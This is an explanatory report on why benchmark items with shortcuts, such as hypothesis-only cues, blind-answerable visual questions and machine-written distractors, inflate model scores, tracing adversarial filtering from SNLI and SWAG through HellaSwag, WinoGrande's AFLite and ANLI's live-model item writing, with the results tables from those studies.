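# Why filtering shortcut-solvable questions out of AI benchmarks stops working as models improve

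## What a shortcut is and how it was first measured (to 2018)

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run different models on the same items and take a high score as evidence of some ability, such as reading comprehension or arithmetic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and described a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric counts the answers that exactly match the official ones.

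Nobody can directly measure the ability that a benchmark is meant to test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quantity a construct, a term from the social sciences, and contrasts it with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. The ability therefore has to be inferred from the score, and construct validity is the extent to which the score supports that inference. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4 percent presented any evidence about construct validity.

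A shortcut is any route to the correct answer that bypasses the ability a benchmark's designers wanted to test. A question can have a shortcut even if nothing is wrong with the question or its official answer. When a model uses one, its answer is scored as correct, and people reading the score credit the model with an ability it may not have.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort shortcuts by where they come from. A statistical shortcut relies on patterns in the benchmark's own questions and answers. Suppose a geography quiz has carefully worded correct options and hastily worded wrong ones, so that the longest option is usually right. A program that always picks the longest option will pass without knowing any geography. A knowledge-based shortcut relies on facts the model learned elsewhere, which let it answer without using part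 of the item. For example, a reading test might print a passage about Paris and then ask which river runs through the city, which a model can answer without the passage. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, also creates shortcuts. If the training data included a web forum where an algebra problem was posted with its solution, the model can reproduce the solution without doing any algebra. Reusing material raises this risk, and 38.2 percent of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

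Researchers usually look for shortcuts with a blind test. They remove an essential part of the input, such as the image from a question about an image, and score a model on what is left. If the questions need the missing part, the model should score at chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. With four equally likely options, that is 25 percent. When some answers are more common than others, always giving the most common one beats random guessing, so the fairer comparison is with the accuracy of that strategy, called the "majority baseline".

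A blind score well above chance shows that a shortcut exists, but not which kind it is or whether a model with the complete input would use it. A score at chance is harder to interpret, because the model may have been too weak to find the shortcut. Brown and colleagues therefore treat their blind measurement as a lower bound. Most early experiments trained a new classifier on the partial input, so it could learn a benchmark's regularities from thousands of labelled examples.

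### Guessing the label from one sentence

The best-known early results come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Each item is labeled "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Yoav Goldberg, a textbook author, wrote in 2017 that solving this task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

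Two datasets dominated the field. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), crowd workers read a Flickr photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels, producing about 550,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. MultiNLI, with about 425,000 pairs, extended the method to premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a classifier only the hypothesis. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so without the premise a classifier should score near the majority baseline on a sound dataset. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf tool that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3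 percent. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9 percent on items from the same genres as its training data and 52.3 percent on items from other genres, against majority baselines of about 35 percent.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same test in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, using a neural network that reads the words in order. It got 69.0 percent on SNLI and about 55 percent on MultiNLI. The two studies' SNLI results are close, so word order added very little and most of the signal must be in the vocabulary.

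To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues ranked every word by its pointwise mutual information with each label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

The value is high when a word and a label occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Heavy smoothing of the counts kept very rare words from topping the list. The results suggest how workers wrote sentences quickly. To write a sentence that had to be true, they made the premise vaguer, replacing a dog with an "animal", a guitar with an "instrument", and an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail that the caption could not confirm, using words like "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions were associated with "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", as well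 as "sleeping", since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the caption describes, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label:

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\mathrm{count}(w,l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}$$

In their SNLI count, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, a score of 1.00. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 over 108 occurrences, and "sleeps" scored 0.95 over 20.

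Patterns like these are called annotation artifacts, meaning clues to the answer that the people or programs that wrote the items left by accident. Some may have come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the five strongest cues for entailment. Length was also a clue. Counting words and punctuation marks together, half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

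The five words that most strongly signaled contradiction in SNLI each appeared in no more than 3.2 percent of the contradictions. The classifier reached 67 percent accuracy by combining many weak hints, so a designer could not have cleaned the dataset by banning a short list of words.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and their classifier clearly beat the majority baseline on six. In one dataset, FN+, a program rather than crowd workers had made the false hypotheses by swapping one word of a sentence for an unsuitable one. This often broke the grammar ("That is the way the system creations"), and the classifier had apparently learned to detect the bad English. In a hand-checked sample, 88 percent of the sentences it correctly called entailed were grammatical, against 20 percent of those it correctly called not entailed.

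The hypotheses in SPR, another of the ten, state properties of things in a sentence, for example that somebody was sentient. The blind classifier scored 86.6 percent against a baseline of 65.4, higher than the best published result from systems that had the premise. It sensibly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Poliak and colleagues put this in a separate category of bias, "not strictly wrong" as language understanding but no test of inference from a premise. In this report's terms it is a knowledge-based shortcut, but the classifier learned that knowledge from the dataset's own training examples, so the border between the two kinds of shortcut is not always sharp.

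Researchers still use the hypothesis-only check. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one on ELECTRA, a network pretrained on general text.

### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

Computer vision researchers had run into the same problem a few years earlier. In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images and told the question writers to ask only questions that required the image. A model given only the question still scored 50.39 percent, compared with 57.75 percent when the image was added. Answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66 percent, slightly more than a model given only the image. The researchers suggested that the question-only model had learned which answers usually go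 with a given wording, such as "yellow" for "What color is the banana?"

Human scores help to decide whether answering without the image is cheating or common sense. People who answered the same questions without the image were right 40.81 percent of the time, about ten points below the question-only model. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reports a proportionally wider gap on DAQUAR, a smaller set of questions about indoor scenes: 17.15 percent for a language-only model, 19.43 percent with the image, and under 8 percent for people without the image. The language-only model had seen thousands of training answers, so it had learned which ones the collection favored and how they were worded. The paper credits the model with something like human common sense, but a simple network is unlikely to have had more of it than the people it beat. Common sense is the better explanation where people also guess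 well. On *Visual7W* (2015), a four-option picture quiz, people without the image got 43.9 percent of the "why" questions right.

Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, removed the question as well as the image on Visual7W. A model given only the four candidate answers chose correctly 52.9 percent of the time, about twice the chance level. Adding the question raised accuracy to 58.5 percent, and adding the image as well raised it to 67.1. They also trained a model on questions and answers from the VQA data and tested it on Visual7W, where it scored 41.1 percent, about half as far above chance as the model trained on Visual7W. Some loss is expected whenever a model is tested on new data, but the drop is consistent with much of the blind score coming from patterns specific to one benchmark.

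Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, described some of those habits. "Tennis" was the answer to 41 percent of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39 percent of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image scored 87 percent, because people tend to ask about things that are in the photograph. The cue lies in the link between a question's wording and its answer, so evening out the answers across the whole dataset would not have removed it. Instead, they had workers look for a second, similar image for each question on which the answer was different. A question-only model gives the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong. Its score fell from 48.21 to 41.40 percent on the new data, and training on that data raised it only to 43.01. The fix was incomplete, partly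 because workers found no suitable second image for 22 percent of the questions.

Models that were given the image often made little use of it. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) found that the models often chose an answer halfway through the question and gave the same answer when the image changed.

### Easy items and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues turned the blind test from a diagnosis into a filter by splitting each test set in two. Items that the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly went into an Easy set, and the rest went into a Hard set. They then trained three of the leading inference models of the day on the ordinary training data, with premises included, and scored them on each set. The table gives accuracy in percent. The MultiNLI results are for the same-genre test set.

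| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. The drop of twenty points or more is real, but the Hard set may understate a model's ability, much as the Easy set overstates it, because it includes the items whose cues point to the wrong label, such as an entailed sentence that contains "no". The classifier that made the split gets every Hard item wrong by construction, and a model that depended wholly on the same cues would do about as badly. DIIN scored 72.7 percent on the Hard set, so it must have made considerable use of the premise.

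Gururangan and colleagues advised caution about deleting the Easy items and keeping only the Hard ones. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, creating a new artifact in which "no" signals that a sentence is not a contradiction. Easy items also teach valid inferences, such as that a dog is an animal, which a model trained without such examples may never learn. The researchers saw the problem in the overall mix rather than in any individual item, and thought that balancing the cues across the three labels might work better than removing them.

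Benchmark designers mostly chose to filter out questions with shortcuts. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial filtering in *SWAG*, citing both hypothesis-only papers as the reason. The procedure replaces wrong answers that a trained model easily rejects. They called a dataset adversarial for a particular model if that model, trained on part of the data, still failed on the rest.

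When a model cannot beat the majority baseline without seeing the premise, how much that proves depends on the model. DPR is one of the four datasets where Poliak and colleagues found no advantage for a classifier that saw only the hypothesis. In DPR, the premise is a sentence like "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis repeats it with "dogs" or "people" in place of "they". The hypothesis contains practically everything in the premise, so a person could judge it without seeing the premise. The 2018 classifier nevertheless scored 49.95 percent, exactly the majority baseline. Later filters would treat an item as sound if a model could not use the cue, and by that rule DPR was sound.

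## SWAG, BERT and HellaSwag: rewriting wrong answers until a model fails (2018–2019)

SWAG is a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Zellers and colleagues built it to test commonsense inference, the ability to judge what is likely in an everyday situation. They used pairs of consecutive captions from YouTube clips and films. Each question gives the first caption and the subject of the second, and the model picks one of four ways to finish the second. In one question, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The correct ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In the wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone as the music plays, or watches dancers from the crowd.

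The real caption supplies the correct ending, so the researchers only had to create the wrong options, called distractors. Crowd workers would probably have left artifacts like those in SNLI. The researchers instead used a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Machine-written text has its own patterns that a classifier can learn to spot, and adversarial filtering was meant to remove them.

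### How adversarial filtering works

The language model first wrote 1,023 different endings for each item. The algorithm assigned nine of them to the item and kept the rest in reserve. It then repeated this cycle:

1. Split the items at random, with 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones. This is the filtering model, because its successes decide which endings have to go.
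3. In the test part, find the "easy" distractors. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the classifier's score for how real an ending looks, distractor $j$ of item $i$ is easy when the real ending outscores it: $f_\theta(x_i^+) > f_\theta(x_{i,j}^-)$.
4. Replace two easy distractors per item with endings from the reserve that score higher than the ones they replace.

The cycle stops when the classifier's accuracy levels off. Because each round uses a new random split, every item is eventually tested, so the finished dataset should be hard for that kind of classifier however it is split. The number of items stays the same, whereas AFLite, a later algorithm, deletes whole items.

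SWAG's filtering model combined four small networks. One used the length of the text and its predictability under a language model, and the other three used the wording of the second sentence. Their combined accuracy fell from about 60 percent to near chance during filtering. To save time, the researchers ran only the length-and-predictability network for the first 100 cycles, and the combined accuracy dropped substantially only after they added the other three. So even during SWAG's construction, distractors that fooled one classifier were still easy for another.

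Zellers and colleagues chose to filter only for style. They noted that some events, such as "riding a horse using a hose", are unlikely in any context, but they did not try to remove such endings. A model could therefore take a shortcut, using general knowledge to rule out absurd endings without reading the first caption.

Finally, crowd workers saw the real ending mixed with five surviving distractors, chose the best two endings and marked any that were gibberish. The real ending was one of the two chosen 73.7 percent of the time. Those items went into the dataset, without any distractor that the worker had marked as gibberish or preferred to the real ending.

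When SWAG was released, the best model, ESIM+ELMo, scored 59.2 percent. It was an inference network that used word representations from a pretrained language model. On a sample of 100 questions, five crowd workers voting together scored 88 percent and one of the researchers scored 85. The best model that saw only the endings scored about 43 percent, when chance was 25, so the endings still contained a shortcut. The researchers wrote that subtle artifacts probably remained and suggested running the filter again as better models arrived.

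### What BERT had learned

Two months later, *BERT* (2018) introduced a better model, a network pretrained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of a specific task. Its larger version, BERT-Large, scored 86.3 percent on SWAG, slightly above the single expert and slightly below the five workers. The human scores were based on only 100 questions, so neither gap means much. The New York Times ran the headline "finally, a machine that can finish your sentence".

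Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG. They fine-tuned and tested BERT-Large on the original dataset and on altered copies. On the original, it scored 86.7 percent on the validation items, which are set aside for checking models during development. Without the context, it still scored 74.8 percent. When they kept the context but shuffled the words within each ending, accuracy fell by less than ten points. With no context and shuffled endings, BERT-Large scored 60.4 percent, which was higher than ESIM+ELMo had scored on the unaltered data.

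The researchers trained BERT separately on each version, so the normally trained model may have relied on the context more than these scores suggest, as in the earlier blind tests. They concluded that models mostly learned to detect the style of machine-written text. The shuffled test supports this, since BERT could answer most items from word choice alone. Some of the 60.4 percent could still reflect plausibility rather than style, because an ending that contains both "horse" and "hose" looks odd in any word order.

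They also varied the amount of training data. With 64 examples, BERT beat ESIM+ELMo trained on the full set, but it needed more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. People need no such training to answer these questions, and the researchers described BERT as a "rapid surface learner" of whatever dataset it was given. BERT's need for so many examples is weaker evidence of this than the shuffling experiment, since a model could also need thousands of examples to learn a genuine skill.

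The most useful experiment tested how much the filtering depended on the program that wrote the distractors. The researchers reran adversarial filtering with BERT-Large as the filtering model, using endings from SWAG's original language model. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75 percent, no matter how many cycles they ran. With endings from GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, it fell below 30 percent. A filter can only choose among the endings it has, so if nearly all of them contain traces that the filtering model can detect, there are no better ones to swap in.

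### Building HellaSwag

HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. Zellers and colleagues dropped the film captions, kept the YouTube ones and added passages from how-to articles on WikiHow.

Filtering worked less well on longer endings. On WikiHow, it lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35 percent for one-sentence endings, 40 percent for two sentences and 50 percent for three, because a longer ending gives the generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. Those mistakes help people too. Before any human checking, people scored 93.5 percent on two-sentence WikiHow endings, but only 60 percent on the much shorter YouTube ones. The researchers settled on two sentences for WikiHow and called this the "Goldilocks zone", where the wrong endings are ridiculous to people but still hard for the best models to detect.

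To fix the YouTube items, HellaSwag had crowd workers flag realistic distractors, replaced those distractors, and kept the 25,000 items on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94 percent, but BERT's accuracy also rose, from 25.5 percent before the check to 51.7 percent on the final test set. Distractors that are clearly wrong to a person tend to be easier for a model too, so the human check partly reversed the filtering.

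The finished benchmark has 70,000 items. These were the test scores at launch, in percent, beside the SWAG scores of the same systems:

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| ESIM+ELMo | 59.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| BERT-Large | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| People (five workers voting) | 88.0 | 95.6 |

Zellers and colleagues observed that a dataset built to be hard for BERT was also hard for every other model they tried. None of those models was stronger than BERT, so this is weaker evidence that the dataset would stay hard for better models. A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored 34.6 percent on HellaSwag, which they saw as a sign that SWAG had taught it little general common sense. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since HellaSwag's wrong answers had been chosen to fool BERT-Large.

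No model stronger than BERT-Large was available, so HellaSwag simulated one by filtering the WikiHow items with the smaller BERT-Base and testing BERT-Large on the result. BERT-Large scored 63 percent, compared with about 41 percent when it had done the filtering itself. The paper treats it as reassuring that the larger model had not solved the task. But BERT-Large has only about three times as many parameters as BERT-Base, and that difference was enough to raise the score by about twenty points.

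### A benchmark that evolves

Zellers and colleagues did not expect HellaSwag to last. They argued that a benchmark for a hard task "cannot be static", so whenever models solved one version, researchers should make another in the same format, using the best generator and the best filtering model of the day. The task itself, rather than just one dataset, would count as solved only when nobody could make a new version that models failed.

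This method works only while language models write badly. The generator has to produce endings that people find absurd but the best classifiers don't. As generators improve, more of their endings are reasonable continuations, which cannot serve as wrong answers. "HellaSwag: Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" accepted this and predicted that commonsense inference would stay unsolved until text generation was solved.

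The HellaSwag paper also estimated how much pretraining a model would need to match people on the benchmark. Extrapolating from the models available at the time, and assuming no better algorithms, the paper estimated a billion hours on a single graphics card, or more than 100,000 years.

### Saturation

BERT-Large scored 47.3 percent on May 19, 2019, on the public HellaSwag leaderboard kept by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019). Human accuracy is 95.6 percent. On July 25, RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, scored 85.2 percent, closing more than three quarters of the gap. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reports 93.9 percent for a later model, and GPT-4 reached 95.3 percent in March 2023. By then HellaSwag was saturated, meaning that the leading models scored too high for the benchmark to be useful in distinguishing them. The leaderboard closed to new entries in November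 2024.

GPT-4 was given only ten worked examples in its prompt, so it had little opportunity to learn HellaSwag's patterns the way BERT had learned SWAG's. Its score could reflect real common sense, but later audits suggest that any model good at recognizing normal text may be able to solve much of the benchmark.

### What later audits found

For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set. It found grammar or spelling errors in 30.9 percent of the contexts, 24.1 percent of the correct endings and 68.6 percent of the sets of wrong endings. In 8 percent of items, more than one ending fitted equally well. In 85.1 percent, at least one wrong ending was nonsense regardless of context, such as advice on improving a car seat "if you use vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

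The 85.1 percent figure is uncertain. Two people annotated 100 items, and on this criterion Gemini agreed with one of them 79 percent of the time and with the other 47 percent. The two people agreed with each other only 40 percent of the time. Absurd distractors were also part of the original design. They become a problem when a reader can tell they are absurd without reading the context.

The same audit measured that directly by testing ten models with and without the context. For most tests, a model's answer was the ending whose words it assigned the highest average log-probability. On average, 68 percent of the answers stayed the same when the context was removed. All ten models answered the same 18 percent of items correctly without it. Qwen 2.5, one of the largest models at about 32 billion parameters, scored 84 percent with the context and about 62 percent without it.

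The context still mattered for some items. Qwen 2.5 got 24 percent of the items right only when the context was included. Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the blind scores, because many of the answers that stayed the same without the context were wrong, and a model that had memorized the items would have got them right. Chizhov and colleagues could not rule out contamination for models whose training data is secret.

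HellaSwag is even easier to answer without the question than other benchmarks are. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) masked every word of the question for three small models, on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks. Average accuracy dropped from 91.4 to 40.5 percent on ARC, a collection of school science questions, but only from 73.3 to 58.0 percent on HellaSwag.

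A blind score can exaggerate the problem if a model infers the missing question from the options and answers it. To account for this, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, gave three strong models only the options and asked them to answer and to guess the question. They counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guess did not match the real question. By this stricter measure, 31 percent of the sampled HellaSwag items had a shortcut.

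Chizhov and colleagues also released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag on which models do worse when prompted with the endings alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested it with a model of only four billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on endings without contexts, much as the HellaSwag researchers had done with SWAG. The model scored 87 percent on HellaSwag and 93 percent on GoldenSwag, so the cleaned version was easier to solve without the contexts. Part of the reason may be that the cleaning, as intended, removed many items with several correct answers, where the endings alone give a classifier the least evidence. Balepur and colleagues found that the share of such items fell from 18 to 4 percent.

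## Deleting predictable items and writing new ones against a live model (2019–2021)

Adversarial filtering needed a program to write many wrong answers, and in SWAG that program's style became a shortcut itself. From 2019, researchers tried two methods that didn't need such a program. In one, they took items that people had written and deleted those whose answers a model could predict too easily. In the other, people wrote items that a model answered immediately, and researchers built the test from the items the model got wrong.

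### AFLite and WinoGrande

*WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the deletion method, AFLite (for "lightweight adversarial filtering"). The researchers wanted a larger and harder version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles that experts wrote in 2011. The puzzles come in near-identical pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Because the two sentences have different answers, a model can't solve both using only the words they share. Models nevertheless scored about 90 percent on a variant of the challenge by 2019, and the researchers suspected that leftover cues explained part of this.

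Crowd workers wrote about 38,000 new pairs of questions, using words from randomly assigned WikiHow articles to keep the topics varied. Three other workers checked each question. The researchers dropped any that most checkers got wrong, found ambiguous or could solve from a few words around the pronoun, which left about 53,000 questions.

AFLite works on embeddings, the lists of numbers in which a neural network encodes a text. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those questions, and used the tuned network to compute one embedding for each of the other 47,000. This expensive step happens only once. The rest of the procedure uses linear classifiers, simple models that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding and choose an answer by whether the sum is high or low. The algorithm repeats this cycle:

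1. Split the remaining items at random, with $t$ items for training and the rest for testing, and train a linear classifier. Do this $m$ times with new splits.
2. Give each item $i$ a predictability score, the share of its test appearances in which a classifier chose the official answer $y_i$. If $E(i)$ is the collection of predictions for the item, the score is

$$\tilde p(i)=\frac{|\{\hat y\in E(i):\hat y=y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}$$

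3. Delete the $k$ items with the highest scores, but only items that score at least $\tau$.
4. Stop if fewer than $k$ items reached that threshold, or if the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size $n$.

In each round of filtering for WinoGrande, the researchers trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 questions each, then deleted up to 500 questions that the classifiers had answered correctly at least 75% of the time.

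A toy dataset of six items shows what one round does. Let $m=8$, $t=3$, $k=2$ and $\tau=0.75$. Each of the eight splits tests three items, so the round produces 24 predictions:

| Item | Times tested | Times correct | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | deleted |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | deleted |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | kept for now |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | kept |
| E | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | kept |
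| F | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | kept |

Item C reaches the threshold, but each round can remove only two items. If A, B and C share a cue, C may also survive the next round, because the new classifiers will have no other example to learn the cue from. Item F stays because the classifiers always get it wrong. It may require real reasoning, contain a cue that points to the wrong answer, or have a label error, and its score is the same in all three cases.

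AFLite reduced WinoGrande to 12,282 questions. In one deleted pair, a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" (the balls) or "dull" (the blocks). A model can solve the pair by matching the positive word with the thing the monkey liked. This pattern doesn't depend on any particular word, so a filter based on word counts would probably have missed it. The deletions also left about a third of the surviving questions without their paired question, and so without the protection that the pairing was meant to give.

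At launch, RoBERTa scored 79.1 percent on the filtered test set and BERT scored 64.9. People scored 94.0, and guessing would score 50. With only the end of each sentence, starting just before where the pronoun would go, RoBERTa scored 50.0, the same as guessing.

The 79.1 percent score came from training on nearly 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had deleted from the benchmark. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on only the 9,248 training questions that survived the filter, it scored at chance. With about 10,000 questions from the unfiltered training set, it scored 74.7 percent. RoBERTa must therefore have learned something from the deleted questions that worked on the surviving ones. Either it learned common sense, in which case AFLite had deleted many good questions, or it learned cues that were still present in the test.

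### Filtering SNLI and ImageNet

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave the method a mathematical basis and applied it to existing benchmarks. An ideal filter would find the subset $S$ of a dataset $D$ that solves

$$\min_{S\subseteq D,\;|S|\ge n}\mathcal{R}(\Phi,S,\mathcal{M})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the embedding and $\mathcal{M}$ is the family of classifiers. $\mathcal{R}$ is the average accuracy of those classifiers when they train on one part of $S$ and predict the rest. It equals the average predictability score if all the splits have the same size. Searching every subset would take exponential time, so AFLite approximates the solution by repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring items. Even the items in the ideal subset might still be predictable with a different embedding or family of classifiers.

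The researchers filtered SNLI three times, with embeddings from ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa. They then trained and tested several models on each version. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
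| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Training items | 550,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

When AFLite used RoBERTa to filter the dataset, RoBERTa's own score fell by 30 points. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3 percent after training on 92,000 randomly chosen items. Human scores also fell by 10 points, so AFLite had also removed items that were easy for legitimate reasons, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged.

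Even filtering with the weak ESIM model lowered RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points, but that was less than half the drop from filtering with RoBERTa itself. The same thing had happened with HellaSwag, where BERT-Large did far better on items filtered with the smaller BERT-Base than on items filtered with BERT-Large.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the best network, EfficientNet-B7, fell from 84.4 to 63.5 percent accuracy after filtering. Training on a random subset of equal size lowered it only to 78.8 percent. The deleted photographs tended to look alike, while those that remained included a monarch butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses. A classifier should recognize those too, but a test made mostly of unusual cases gives a poor estimate of its accuracy on ordinary ones.

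If AFLite removes shortcuts, a model trained on the filtered data should do better on tests that lack those shortcuts. The best evidence comes from HANS, a set of inference items on which judging by word overlap gives the wrong answer. RoBERTa trained on 182,000 filtered SNLI items scored higher in all three HANS categories than RoBERTa trained on all 550,000 (94.1 against 88.4 percent, 46.3 against 28.2, and 38.5 against 21.7). The last gain is uncertain because the results varied widely between training runs.

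Other outside tests showed small gains or small losses. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers, a model trained on the filtered data scored 10.4 percent. Training on a random subset of the same size led to a score of 8.5 percent, and training on the full data led to 20.6 percent. Filtering chose better training photographs than random selection did, but deleting the other 60 percent lowered the score by more than the better selection raised it.

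### Writing items against a live model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had people filter the items of their dataset, ANLI, while writing them. For each item, a crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "entailment", and wrote a hypothesis to match. A model answered immediately, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

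In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote, "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The model labeled this sentence "neutral", but both checkers agreed with the worker that the passage entails it.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and had the workers write new items against it. The test sets contain only verified model errors, so the BERT model from round 1 necessarily scores zero on that round's test set. The full dataset has about 163,000 training items and 3,200 test items.

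| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the workers faced | BERT-Large | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Verified model errors, percent of examples | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| RoBERTa after training on all rounds, percent correct | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, trained and tested without the passage | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

Workers found it harder to trick the later models. Errors rose slightly in round 3 because it included new kinds of text, such as news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages, the error rate fell to 6.9 percent.

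The last row of the table weakens the claim that live writing prevents artifacts. Nie and colleagues described the blind scores as slightly above chance (33.3 percent), but in round 2 the margin is 13 points. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29 and 33 percent on the three rounds, so the old cues no longer worked. The workers had avoided cues that the live model already knew but left new ones that a model could learn from ANLI's training data. In rounds 2 and 3, access to the passage raised RoBERTa's score by less than three points, which Nie and colleagues took as a sign of how difficult the items were.

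*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform for four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Researchers could start a new round whenever models caught up, as Zellers and colleagues had proposed for HellaSwag. The first question-answering round came from *Beat the AI* (2020), where people wrote questions about a passage until the model's answer shared too few words with theirs. By the time of the *Dynabench* paper, the platform held about 268,000 items. Validated model errors made up between 34 and 44 percent of the items in the three tasks besides inference, though the tasks are hard to compare because they used different models and interfaces. Items of this kind are expensive, with an ANLI item costing about a dollar to write and check, roughly twice as much as a validated SNLI item.

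### When the filtering model is also a competitor

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and only two of the questions they miss are the same. On a test made from the first model's ten failures, the first model scores 0 percent and the second scores 80 percent. A test made from the second model's failures reverses the scores, although the models are equally good.

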